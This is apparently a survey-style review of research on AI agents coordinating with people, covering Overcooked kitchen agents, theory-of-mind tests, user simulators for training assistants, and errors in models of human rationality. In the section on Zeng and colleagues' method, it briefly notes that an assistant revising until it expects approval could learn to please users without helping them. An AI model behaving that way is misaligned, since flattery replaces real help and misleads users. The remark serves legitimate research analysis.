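The generator had learned only from simulated games, and in both kitchens the agent beat one trained with a clone of people. This is further evidence that good partners can be made without human data. However, Chaudhary and colleagues did not include the 2024 study's agent that combined human and simulated data, which had done best in both kitchens. Their experiment therefore leaves open whether human data would still help an agent that practises with well-chosen simulated partners.

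### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their results. A clone of people behaves less consistently than a self-play agent, so it leads its partner into a wider range of situations. The human-model agent might have done better because of this variety, and not because the clone resembled people. They thought this unlikely, since population-based training should also have added variety but did not help. But they suggested testing it by training one agent to work in any kitchen.

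Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The agent played only with itself during training. With real people, it outscored agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen, and people rated it more highly as a partner than any of the alternatives.

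A simpler game suggests how varied surroundings can help. Two players, red and blue, have to reach different goals. If the goals never move, agents trained by self-play can settle on a convention such as "red goes up", which fails with a partner who has learned the opposite. If the goals and starting positions change every time, this convention stops working, and the agent may learn to watch where its partner is going. Jha and colleagues' agent scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners in a version of the game it had not practised. A perfect partner would have scored 0.96.

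In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the original kitchens. They expanded an agent's training to include situations that unfamiliar partners might create, and its performance improved. They therefore attributed most failures to unfamiliar situations rather than a deeper difficulty with coordination, and concluded that the game was not a suitable test of coordination with new partners.

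If they are right, the original experiment is weaker evidence that agents need to model people than it first appeared. An agent may fail with a person for much the same reason it would fail in a rearranged kitchen. But Gessler and colleagues also built a harder version of the game in which covering every situation was not enough. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the main changes are that players see only part of the kitchen, the recipe varies at random, and not everyone knows what it is. In some versions, players can share the recipe only through signals whose meaning they have to work out.

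*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also found that practising in varied surroundings was sometimes not enough. In one game, two players had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, an agent that had practised by self-play in varied surroundings scored about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners.

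They then tested the combined method with 73 people in two of the original kitchens. It scored higher than five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play and the self-play method of Jha and colleagues, although it had never practised in either kitchen. People also rated it the most adaptable. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) similarly found, in a test with 40 participants, that practising with varied, imperfect partners prepared agents to work with people.

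Zhang and colleagues trained their agent both to play the game and to predict what it would look like after the next step. To predict this well, the agent had to anticipate its partner's move. Removing the prediction task made the agent worse at playing with other agents, but the researchers did not test the change with people.

The trained agent predicted people's moves better than chance. A simple classifier could also estimate its partner's skill from the agent's internal activity, and did so more accurately as the game went on. With people, these estimates loosely matched how much experience they said they had with the game. The agent seemed to use this information. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but used the other pot with a weaker partner, to make sure at least one soup got started.

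So an agent can acquire a human model without human data. The model is crude, since it captures a partner's general skill better than what the partner intends to do next. It also falls between the explicit and implicit kinds, because the agent can output predictions but doesn't use them to choose its actions. The study included no agent trained on human data, so it doesn't show whether such data would have produced a better model.

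### What small games can show

A small game lets researchers change one part of an agent's training and measure the effect on teamwork, which they can't do by watching a finished product. They learned from such games that an agent can work well with strangers without an explicit human model, and that practising with weak partners matters more than practising with many experts.

Scores can still hide large differences between partners, because people compensate for bad ones. Liang and colleagues found that people scored higher as they played more rounds, and about half of their participants were new to the game. A person can also earn points by doing most of the work alone, so researchers in several of these studies asked people how they felt about their partners.

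Tests with proxy humans cannot replace tests with people. Yu, Gao and colleagues found that learned models reproduced only a narrow part of how people played. Liang and colleagues did not use a proxy to judge agents trained with a clone, because those agents can exploit habits that clones share with each other but not with people.

The kitchens also leave out much of what makes people hard to work with. In the original version, both players can see everything, a game lasts about a minute, and nobody can talk. Everyone knows how to score points, even if some people prefer making tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if the reward in training differs from how people approach the task. For example, a programmer might care whether code is readable, familiar or easy to change, but a reward based on passing tests would not include any of this.

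Larger tasks also make it harder to prepare an agent for every kind of partner. Strouse and colleagues expect that more complex games might need an unrealistically large pool of training partners. Recording enough of people's behaviour becomes harder too, because 16 games can show how people move around a small kitchen but would cover very little of what they do in a real one.

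## Do language-model assistants gain from modelling their users?

The kitchen agents could watch everything their partners did. A language-model assistant often has only a few typed messages, and the user may not have decided exactly what they want. Researchers have tried to help assistants understand their users by making them reason about the user's mind and by training them with user simulators. People have noticed little difference from techniques that raise scores on theory-of-mind tests, but training with a simulator fitted to records of real users has produced an assistant that people preferred.

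### Theory-of-mind tests

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models are based on a test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child has to understand that Sally believes something false. The versions for language models usually consist of a short story, a question and a list of possible answers.

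A model that passes can keep track of what a character in a story believes. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, investigated whether getting better at these tests also makes a model more useful to the person talking to it. They tried four techniques:

- Foresee and Reflect is a prompt that has the model predict how a situation may develop, and think about this before it responds.
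- Perspective taking is a prompt that has the model consider the situation using only what the other person knows.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on theory-of-mind stories with the correct answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answering questions about such stories correctly.

They adapted each technique to conversation, for example by replacing the main character's name in the training stories with "I". They applied the techniques to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both far behind current models, but could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. The techniques improved both models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

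In simulated conversations about maths, physics, moral questions, coding and document editing, no technique produced a statistically significant improvement. The best version of GPT-4o answered 83.4 per cent of the maths, physics and moral questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for the ordinary model. All four versions of Llama did slightly worse overall than the ordinary model, and one scored 6.6 percentage points lower in physics.

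The results were better for emotional support. Foresee and Reflect raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of counselling conversations and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another. Both gains were significant. But training Llama on the stories lowered its scores for ethical conduct. In one set of conversations, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 5.92 to 5.52.

One hundred people then talked to versions of one of the two models about a personal difficulty, such as a crisis at work. In each of three rounds, they ranked the anonymous replies. Gong and colleagues measured how much the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The score was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama, so people had hardly any shared preference for one technique over another, or over the unmodified model.

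This is good evidence that story-based tests poorly predict how useful an assistant will be, but weaker evidence about whether assistants gain from modelling their users. A maths question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so the model needs to infer little about the person who asked. Only the emotional-support conversations involved people, and they wanted different things from the model and may have disagreed for good reasons.

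One of the team's examples suggests another explanation. A user writes only that they took photos at an art gallery. The ordinary model offers to answer any questions, while the modified versions guess what the user might want to ask. Their guesses may be sensible, but they come from the same one-line message, because none of the four techniques gave the model any new information about the user.

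The user's theory of mind seems to matter more than the assistant's. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people whose prompts show no sign of theory of mind get no measurable benefit from an AI's help.

### Learning from earlier sessions

The coding assistant that Zhou, Chen and colleagues built does get new information, because a second agent keeps a record of the user's past sessions. They tested it on 500 software problems, rewritten as vague requests from simulated developers. Each developer had one of 15 profiles drawn from 453 real coding sessions. Some developers would answer only one question at a time, and might refuse to help an assistant that asked too many.

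With Claude Sonnet 4 as the underlying model, the assistant solved 59.7 per cent of the problems, while the same coding agent without the user model solved 18.1 per cent. The gap was much smaller in another test, where requests were vague but the simulated users had no individual profiles. There the assistant solved 63.4 per cent and the agent without the user model solved 51.9 per cent.

A solution counted as correct if it passed the original software tests, so matching a developer's taste in code could help only indirectly. The record may have helped mainly by showing the assistant how to get information from each developer. Much of the gain may also have come from using the history, rather than from having a separate agent interpret it.

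Seventeen professional developers then used the assistant in their own work for three weeks. They accepted or partly accepted 86 per cent of the 174 suggestions that came from the user model. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. One suggestion that developers found useful was to add tests for a new function, which is good advice for almost any programmer. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't show how much the assistant had learned about each person.

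### Predicting the user's next reply

If an assistant overlooks a requirement, the user has to read the answer, notice the problem and explain it. An assistant could often predict these complaints from the conversation so far. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained one to do this and to fix the problem before the user sees it. On each turn, it works as follows:

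1. It makes a short plan and decides whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed the user.
2. If it writes a draft, it also predicts how the user will reply to it.
3. A fixed set of rules, based on common phrases, labels the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied.
4. If the label is "unsatisfied", the assistant revises the draft and makes a new prediction. It shows the user the draft once it expects her to be satisfied, or after three revisions.

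The assistant learns to make these predictions from the user's replies. The user replies only to the drafts she sees, so Zeng and colleagues also need replies to the drafts that the assistant discarded. Their "user" is a language model, so they can prompt it for a reply to each one. Real people would have to read every discarded draft to provide the same replies.

Training reduces the following *prediction loss*, averaged over all the drafts:

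prediction loss = −(1/n) × ln P(user's reply | conversation and draft)

Here n is the length of the reply in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. The loss is low when the assistant gives a high probability to what the user wrote.

The assistant also has to learn to do the task, so Zeng and colleagues combine this with reinforcement learning. The assistant has several conversations about the same task, and training reinforces its behaviour in those with above-average rewards:

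reward = task score − 0.01 × user effort

The task score and the effort both range from 0 to 1, and effort depends on the number of turns and the length of the messages. To keep the focus on the task, Zeng and colleagues limit the prediction loss to at most half the influence of reinforcement learning on each update.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the simulated user. In the table, the maths score is the percentage of competition problems solved, and the coding score is the percentage of software tests passed. The writing score measures how closely the wording matches a reference document, with 100 for an exact match.

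| Assistant | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafts and revises, no prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.5 percentage points in maths. Having the assistant plan, predict and revise, without training its predictions, accounted for 3.7 of those points. Training the predictions added only 1.8 points, about the size of the standard error on each maths score. The stronger evidence for prediction training is that it raised scores on all three tasks, both with and without the penalty for user effort. Without the penalty, it added 5 points in maths.

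Prediction training also saved the user some work, as she sent 8 per cent fewer replies in coding and 17 per cent fewer in writing. The predictions improved most in coding, where their word overlap with the user's replies reached 43.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 12.8 for an assistant with the same reward but no prediction training.

Part of the advantage came from continuing the conversation. The assistant trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped after its first program, even if the program failed. When the first program failed, its average score stayed at 30.0, while the assistant trained with the full method used the user's feedback to reach 46.2.

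When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to keep the assistant asking questions, its scores fell on all three tasks. Without this change, it stopped asking questions in the maths task but asked about a third of the time in the writing task, where the request left out most of what the user wanted.

No real people took part in these tests. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the assistant with the same simulated user, whose replies may be much easier to predict than a person's. The simulated user also had the correct answers to the maths problems, which people asking for help seldom have, so predicting that it will complain is much the same as predicting that the answer is wrong. The gain in maths may therefore come from the assistant learning to check its own work rather than learning much about people. An assistant that revises until it expects approval could also learn to please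 users without helping them, although most of the reward here came from the task itself.

### Practising with simulated users

An assistant can also learn about users without making explicit predictions, as the kitchen agents did by practising with simulated partners. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how realistic the simulated user is.

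They compared two main kinds of simulator. One was a language model instructed to play a user who has a certain goal and doesn't give too much detail. This method is the most common because it needs no human data. The other was the same model fine-tuned by behaviour cloning on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with each simulator. They kept everything else the same, including the language models that scored the conversations. They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from that reply, for at least five turns.

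People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3 per cent of the time. Both preferences for the assistant trained with the fitted simulator were statistically significant but modest.

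Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but the assistant scored only 72.9 with the fitted simulator. The self-play agents in the kitchens had a similar weakness. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing model, which it had not trained with.

Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing more realistic. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat. Each task has a checklist of what a good reply should do, and the table shows the percentage of checklist items each assistant satisfied.

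| Simulated user in training | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1 |
| Role-playing model | 53.6 |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 56.6 |
| Role-playing model with varied personas | 57.7 |
| Model fitted to real users | 61.5 |

Adding personas, such as an impatient user who expects short answers, closed about half the gap between the basic role-playing model and the fitted one. Of the two role-playing versions, people tested only the assistant trained with the basic model, and they might have liked the assistant trained with personas better. WildBench may also favour the fitted simulator, because its tasks come from the same collection as the simulator's training data. The test with 283 people did not have this problem.

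Using a larger model to role-play users from personas made no significant difference. The assistant satisfied 57.7 per cent of the items when a 14-billion-parameter model played the user, and 59.2 per cent when a newer 32-billion-parameter model did. With fitted simulators, however, the figure rose from 60.7 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 64.8 per cent at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's greater fluency does not make it more like a person, whereas fine-tuning a larger model captures more of how people write. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5 was not much better at imitating users than an 8-billion-parameter model.

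The results also varied by task. The assistant produced with the fitted simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist in creative writing, and 10.2 points more in editing, than the one produced with the basic role-playing model. The two did not differ significantly in maths and coding. These tasks often have a correct answer, so success depends mostly on whether the assistant can find it.

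### Evidence that role-playing can be enough

Training assistants with role-playing simulators has helped real users in at least one other study. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes an assistant trained this way. In a test with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent.

Suh and colleagues followed the same procedure in their own test with people, so the way people compared the assistants probably doesn't explain the different results. The difference in rewards might explain them. The CollabLLM method simulates how the conversation could continue after a reply, and rewards the reply for its expected long-term effect. Suh and colleagues scored each conversation as a whole, which makes it harder for an assistant to learn which of its replies helped. The two studies also used different tasks and assistants, so the cause remains unclear.

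*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) also found only a small advantage for fitted simulators. The assistant was even smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters. On WildBench, it satisfied 28.8 per cent of the checklist items before training, 39.8 per cent after practice with a role-playing model and 40.6 per cent after practice with a fitted one. The assistant may have been so weak at the start that practice with almost any simulator would have helped.

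Naous and colleagues focused on what users think but do not say. Using a language model to label users' replies in WildChat, they found criticism of the assistant in only 14 per cent and praise in about 1 per cent. A dissatisfied user may simply rephrase the question. They therefore trained a user simulator to write a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message.

With these ratings as the reward, the assistant satisfied 41.4 per cent of the checklist. This was barely better than the result with a separate model as the judge, but it took less than half the computing. The ratings also matched real people's ratings better than a role-playing model of the same size did (a correlation of 0.38 against 0.24). A correlation of 0.38 is still weak, so an assistant that maximises the simulator's ratings would often be maximising something people don't care about.

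### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely simulated users resemble people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study 451 people played the role across 165 tasks. The researchers then had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

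Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare how simulated and real users write, share information, ask for clarification and react to problems. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. For each feature of users' behaviour, such as the share of their messages that are short, the similarity is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller value ÷ (simulator's value + people's value)

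For example, 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. The similarity is therefore 100 × 2 × 1 ÷ 30, or about 7. GPT-4o was also polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent of people's.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while comparing groups of people with each other gave a score of 92.7. Simulators tended to be more cooperative than people and to give more of the necessary details at once, which made the agent's task easier. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

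The gap may be even larger for newer models. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent of the time when three leading models played the customer, but 63.6 per cent of the time with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported the same 63.6 per cent for an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from those earlier conversations, some of the gap could reflect improvements in the agent.

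Simulated users can also do the agent's work for it. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a person complained that a program was not updating properly. A simulated version of this user found a mistake in the code and told the agent how to fix it. In another example, two agents had to create a logo and a banner. One made the images, while the other only wrote prompts the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect.

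Telling a simulator to act more like a person is not a reliable solution. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave a simulator a prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Using people in such tests has limitations too. The participants were playing assigned roles, and someone who has really lost a flight booking might be less patient.

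### Realism scores and better assistants

The index seems to contradict what Suh and colleagues found. Four of the 31 simulators were models fine-tuned to simulate users or behave more like people, and they scored 46.9 to 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on users' messages from WildChat and scored 62.0, while GPT-4o scored 71.2 by role-playing. Suh and colleagues used the basic method behind UserLM-8B to build the simulator that trained their best assistant. A developer who chose a simulator by its score might therefore reject the kind used to train an assistant people preferred.

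One reason may be that the two studies needed the simulator to do different things. In τ-bench, it has to play a particular customer and keep track of a detailed set of instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think such models make the agent fail more often because they follow instructions poorly, not because they are more realistic. In an open-ended conversation about a blog post, the simulator has much less to keep track of. It can still be useful for practice if it imitates the way people write vague requests, change their minds and leave things out.

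The index also compares averages, whereas an assistant in training needs to meet a range of users. Suppose half of people write 5 words per message and the other half write 45. A simulator that always writes 25 words would match the average, but an assistant that practised with it would never meet either kind of user. A simulator that sometimes wrote 5 words and sometimes 60 might prepare the assistant better, even if it matched the average less closely.

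The index may also miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave simulators ten kinds of fault, such as changing the user's goal or approving broken work, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. The part of the index that measures behaviour detected none of the faults, and three other sets of measures detected five or six. Their own set detected all ten, but they had also designed the faults. They also used the index on longer projects, such as building apps, which it was not designed for.

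A simulator trained on human data can score well on the index, even though UserLM-8B did not. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS on real conversations and on people's own reports of why they sent each message. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 realistic behaviours, including changing requirements partway through and refusing to clarify a request. The 9-billion-parameter version scored higher on the index than the leading general-purpose models they tested.

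MIMESIS also seemed better for training agents. Phan and colleagues tested agents with nine simulators that had not been used in training. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and scored higher with all nine simulators. No people took part in this comparison.

When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, MIMESIS came last overall. It matched the general patterns of users' behaviour fairly well, with a score of 82, but scored only 61 for keeping to an individual user's goals, requirements and style. Unlike some of the others, it saw only what the agent wrote, not the files the agent produced. Still, its scores suggest that a model can learn how people generally behave without being good at imitating a particular person.

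The same comparison shows that a more realistic simulator can be less useful for some purposes. A role-playing model, GPT-5-mini, best reproduced real users' ranking of nine agents, with a score of 57. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 47 for ranking, although it resembled users more closely on both of the other measures. A company choosing between two agents may therefore need a different simulator from one that wants to train an agent to cope with confusing users.

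### What the helpful methods add

The techniques that Gong and colleagues tested gave the model new ways to reason about a message it already had. The more successful methods gave assistants more evidence about users, such as a developer's past sessions, the user's reply to a draft or behaviour recorded in thousands of conversations. An assistant cannot deduce from general knowledge of people that a particular programmer hates long comments, however well it does on false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne story.

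But the kind of feedback matters. The role-playing model that Suh and colleagues used also replied to everything its assistant wrote, yet the assistant was no better with real people. The replies showed the assistant what worked with that model. More realistic replies can help, and a reward that shows the assistant which of its messages were useful may also help.

The assistant also has to act on what it infers. In Wu and colleagues' tests of teamwork, models often recognised a problem and failed anyway. Zeng and colleagues' method addresses this by making another revision automatically whenever it predicts a complaint, but its gains came from a simulated user who knew the right answers. The coding assistant with a record of past sessions has not yet outperformed an ordinary one in a test with real developers. The two methods that did improve on an ordinary assistant in tests with people,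 fitted simulators and CollabLLM, used simulated users only in training. Neither gave the finished assistant a separate component for predicting what its user would do.

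## What happens when the agent's model of a person is wrong?

A wrong model of a person can make an agent almost certain of something false. Suppose the cook in the narrow kitchen is talking on the phone and wandering at random, with no interest in onions or plates. The robot still uses the noisily rational model with β = 1, so every step she takes towards the onions multiplies the odds it gives to her wanting them by e², or about 7.4. After three steps that way, the robot is 99.8 per cent sure that she wants the onions.

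If a cook chooses each direction at random, her first three steps go the same way a quarter of the time, and the robot becomes 99.8 per cent sure of one goal. Otherwise two of the steps cancel out, but the robot is still 88 per cent sure of one goal. Watching her for longer makes the error worse. After nine random steps, the robot is at least 99.8 per cent sure of one goal about half the time, because random steps tend to carry her further from where she started.

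The robot makes this mistake because it compares the two goals only with each other. A cook who wants onions would take those three steps 68 per cent of the time, and one who wants plates would take them 0.2 per cent of the time. The robot never considers that the cook might be wandering, though a wandering cook would take them 12.5 per cent of the time.

### Noticing that the model is failing

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, propose that the robot estimate β as it goes. They treat β as a measure of how well the model explains what the person is doing, and call it "model confidence". A low value might mean that she is acting at random, or that she has a good reason the model leaves out, such as a spill on the floor. Either way, the robot should be less sure where she will go next. Their robot works as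 follows:

1. It considers about ten possible values of β and gives each a probability.
2. When the person moves, it uses Bayes' rule to favour the values that made her move likely. It also lets older moves count for less.
3. It predicts where she might be at each future moment by averaging over the values. If low values are likely, the predictions spread out over a wider area.
4. It rejects any path with more than a 1 per cent chance of a collision at some moment, and plans again as she moves.

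A version with only two values of β shows how this would help in the kitchen. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 1 or 0, where 0 means that the cook moves at random. After she takes three steps towards the onions, it is 86 per cent sure that she wants them, whereas a robot that kept β at 1 would be 99.8 per cent sure. If she then takes two steps back, the probability that β is 1 falls from 73 to 15 per cent. The robot now gives her a 54 per cent chance of stepping towards the onions next, compared with 79 per cent if it had kept β at 1.

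Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking through three settings, then replayed the 48 walks in simulations where a drone had to fly past the walkers. They compared a drone that updated β, its confidence in its model of the person, with one that always treated its model as reliable and one that never did. When people walked straight to a goal that was in the drone's model, all three drones did about equally well.

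In the second setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

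The method assumes that people don't react to the drone, and the recorded walkers could not. The 1 per cent limit is also less strict than it sounds because, to save time, the drone checks only the riskiest moment on each path, which underestimates the risk of the whole path.

Updating β also helps only when the model's predictions fail. If the cook walks straight to the tap beside the onions, every step is consistent with her wanting onions, so the robot becomes more confident in its model.

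### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Even an agent that always predicts a person correctly can be wrong about what she wants. Here are two descriptions of the cook:

- She wants to reach the onions, and she usually picks the better action for reaching them.
- She wants to avoid the onions, and she usually picks the worse action for avoiding them.

The second description reverses the sign of both β and the value in the noisily rational formula. The formula multiplies them, so the minus signs cancel and both cooks behave identically. But a helpful robot should bring onions to the first cook and keep them away from the second.

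*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this. It describes a person as a reward, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into actions, including her mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. More observation cannot solve the problem, since the proof assumes that the agent already knows what she would do in every situation.

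When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the cook's goal and her planner leaves her predicted behaviour the same and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Some of the simplest descriptions are absurd, such as one in which she wants nothing and just happens to act this way.

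A realistic description is probably longer because it has to specify people's many biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic description is longer but don't prove it, and their results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

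One solution is to add assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. For instance, assuming that β is positive rules out the interpretation that the cook is trying to avoid onions and keeps failing. Armstrong and Mindermann think the noisily rational model assumes too much, because people's mistakes are not just random, and they hope a weaker set of assumptions will be enough.

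The robot could also look for other evidence, or ask the cook what she wants. But her answer is also behaviour, so the robot has to assume something about how her answers relate to her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. Still, it is usually safer to assume that a cook who asks for onions wants onions than to rely on a detailed theory of how she walks.

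The problem matters less to an agent that only has to predict people. A self-driving car can avoid a pedestrian without determining whether he is crossing the road on purpose or by mistake, but an agent trying to help him has to determine which it is.

### How much a small error matters

Any assumption about how people make mistakes will be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a wrong assumption distorts the goals an agent infers. They compared the *model error*, the gap between the action probabilities in the agent's model and the person's actual ones, with the *reward error*, the squared distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

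In the worst case, when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a reward error more than half the largest possible. Suppose a robot has recorded the cook putting her hand exactly 31.4159 centimetres along the counter, a spot she happens to favour only when she wants plates. A model without this habit is almost perfect, because the habit involves such a tiny part of the counter, but a robot using that model would miss that the recorded action means she wants plates.

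Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's quirks have to match the recorded actions exactly. They also proved a more favourable result:

average reward error ≤ (2 ÷ c) × model error

Here c is a positive number that is larger when each action points more clearly to a particular reward. Halving the model error halves the limit on the average reward error. The result requires that, as a reward increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. This condition is often reasonable. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

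Researchers have also derived limits on the model error for particular biases, though these can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person has five possible actions, with rewards of at most 1, and each step of waiting reduces a reward's value to her by 20 per cent. If the model assumes 10 per cent, the formula guarantees only that the model error is at most 50. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have an error of at most 1.6.

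Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how their actions would turn out or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the error in the model of the person increased. They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an agent that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The agent's estimate steadily improved as the researchers made its model more like the real players.

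This test had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, and it used behaviour cloning to combine the ten players into a single simulated person. A programmer's goals for a piece of code involve many more unknowns. The researchers also knew where the pad was, so they could measure both errors. Outside an experiment, nobody can check a model of how people pursue their goals without first knowing those goals.

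Leaving a bias out of an agent's model of a person can do much more harm than a small error in the model. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that an agent was far worse at inferring what a person wanted when it wrongly assumed she was noisily rational than when it knew her biases. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she has not noticed a better one further away. An agent that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much to her as the other.

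### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

A language model also makes assumptions about people, but nobody wrote them down, so researchers have to infer them from its predictions. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with 9,831 choices between gambles. It compares the predictions with *expected value*, the average amount a gamble pays. A 50 per cent chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so someone who always maximised expected value would choose the gamble over a guaranteed $4, though many people would take the $4.

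In a study by Liu and colleagues, people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the option with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that option, but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were less rational but matched people's choices even less well, with a correlation of 0.48. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

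This mistake is easy to miss because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. In a second test, the models and people inferred what someone liked from the same choices, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. An assistant can therefore seem to understand people well and still predict them badly.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) included some newer models in a test based on the *beauty contest*, a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to a fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else works this out and picks 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero.

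The table compares the models' average guesses against 17 undergraduates with those of students in a 1995 experiment. The best-guess row is calculated from the students' averages.

| Player | Half the average | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students in 1995 | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Best guess against them | about 13 | about 24 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
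| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says the models often play "too smart" and lose. This is clearly true of Llama 4 Maverick and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But all the models should have guessed lower than the students, because the winning number is only a fraction of the students' average. In the first game, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right and GPT-4o guessed too high.

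The instructions also told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so a low guess might mean that it was bad at playing a student rather than that it overestimated students. All five models did adjust to their opponents, guessing higher against people described as doing badly on a test of careful reasoning.

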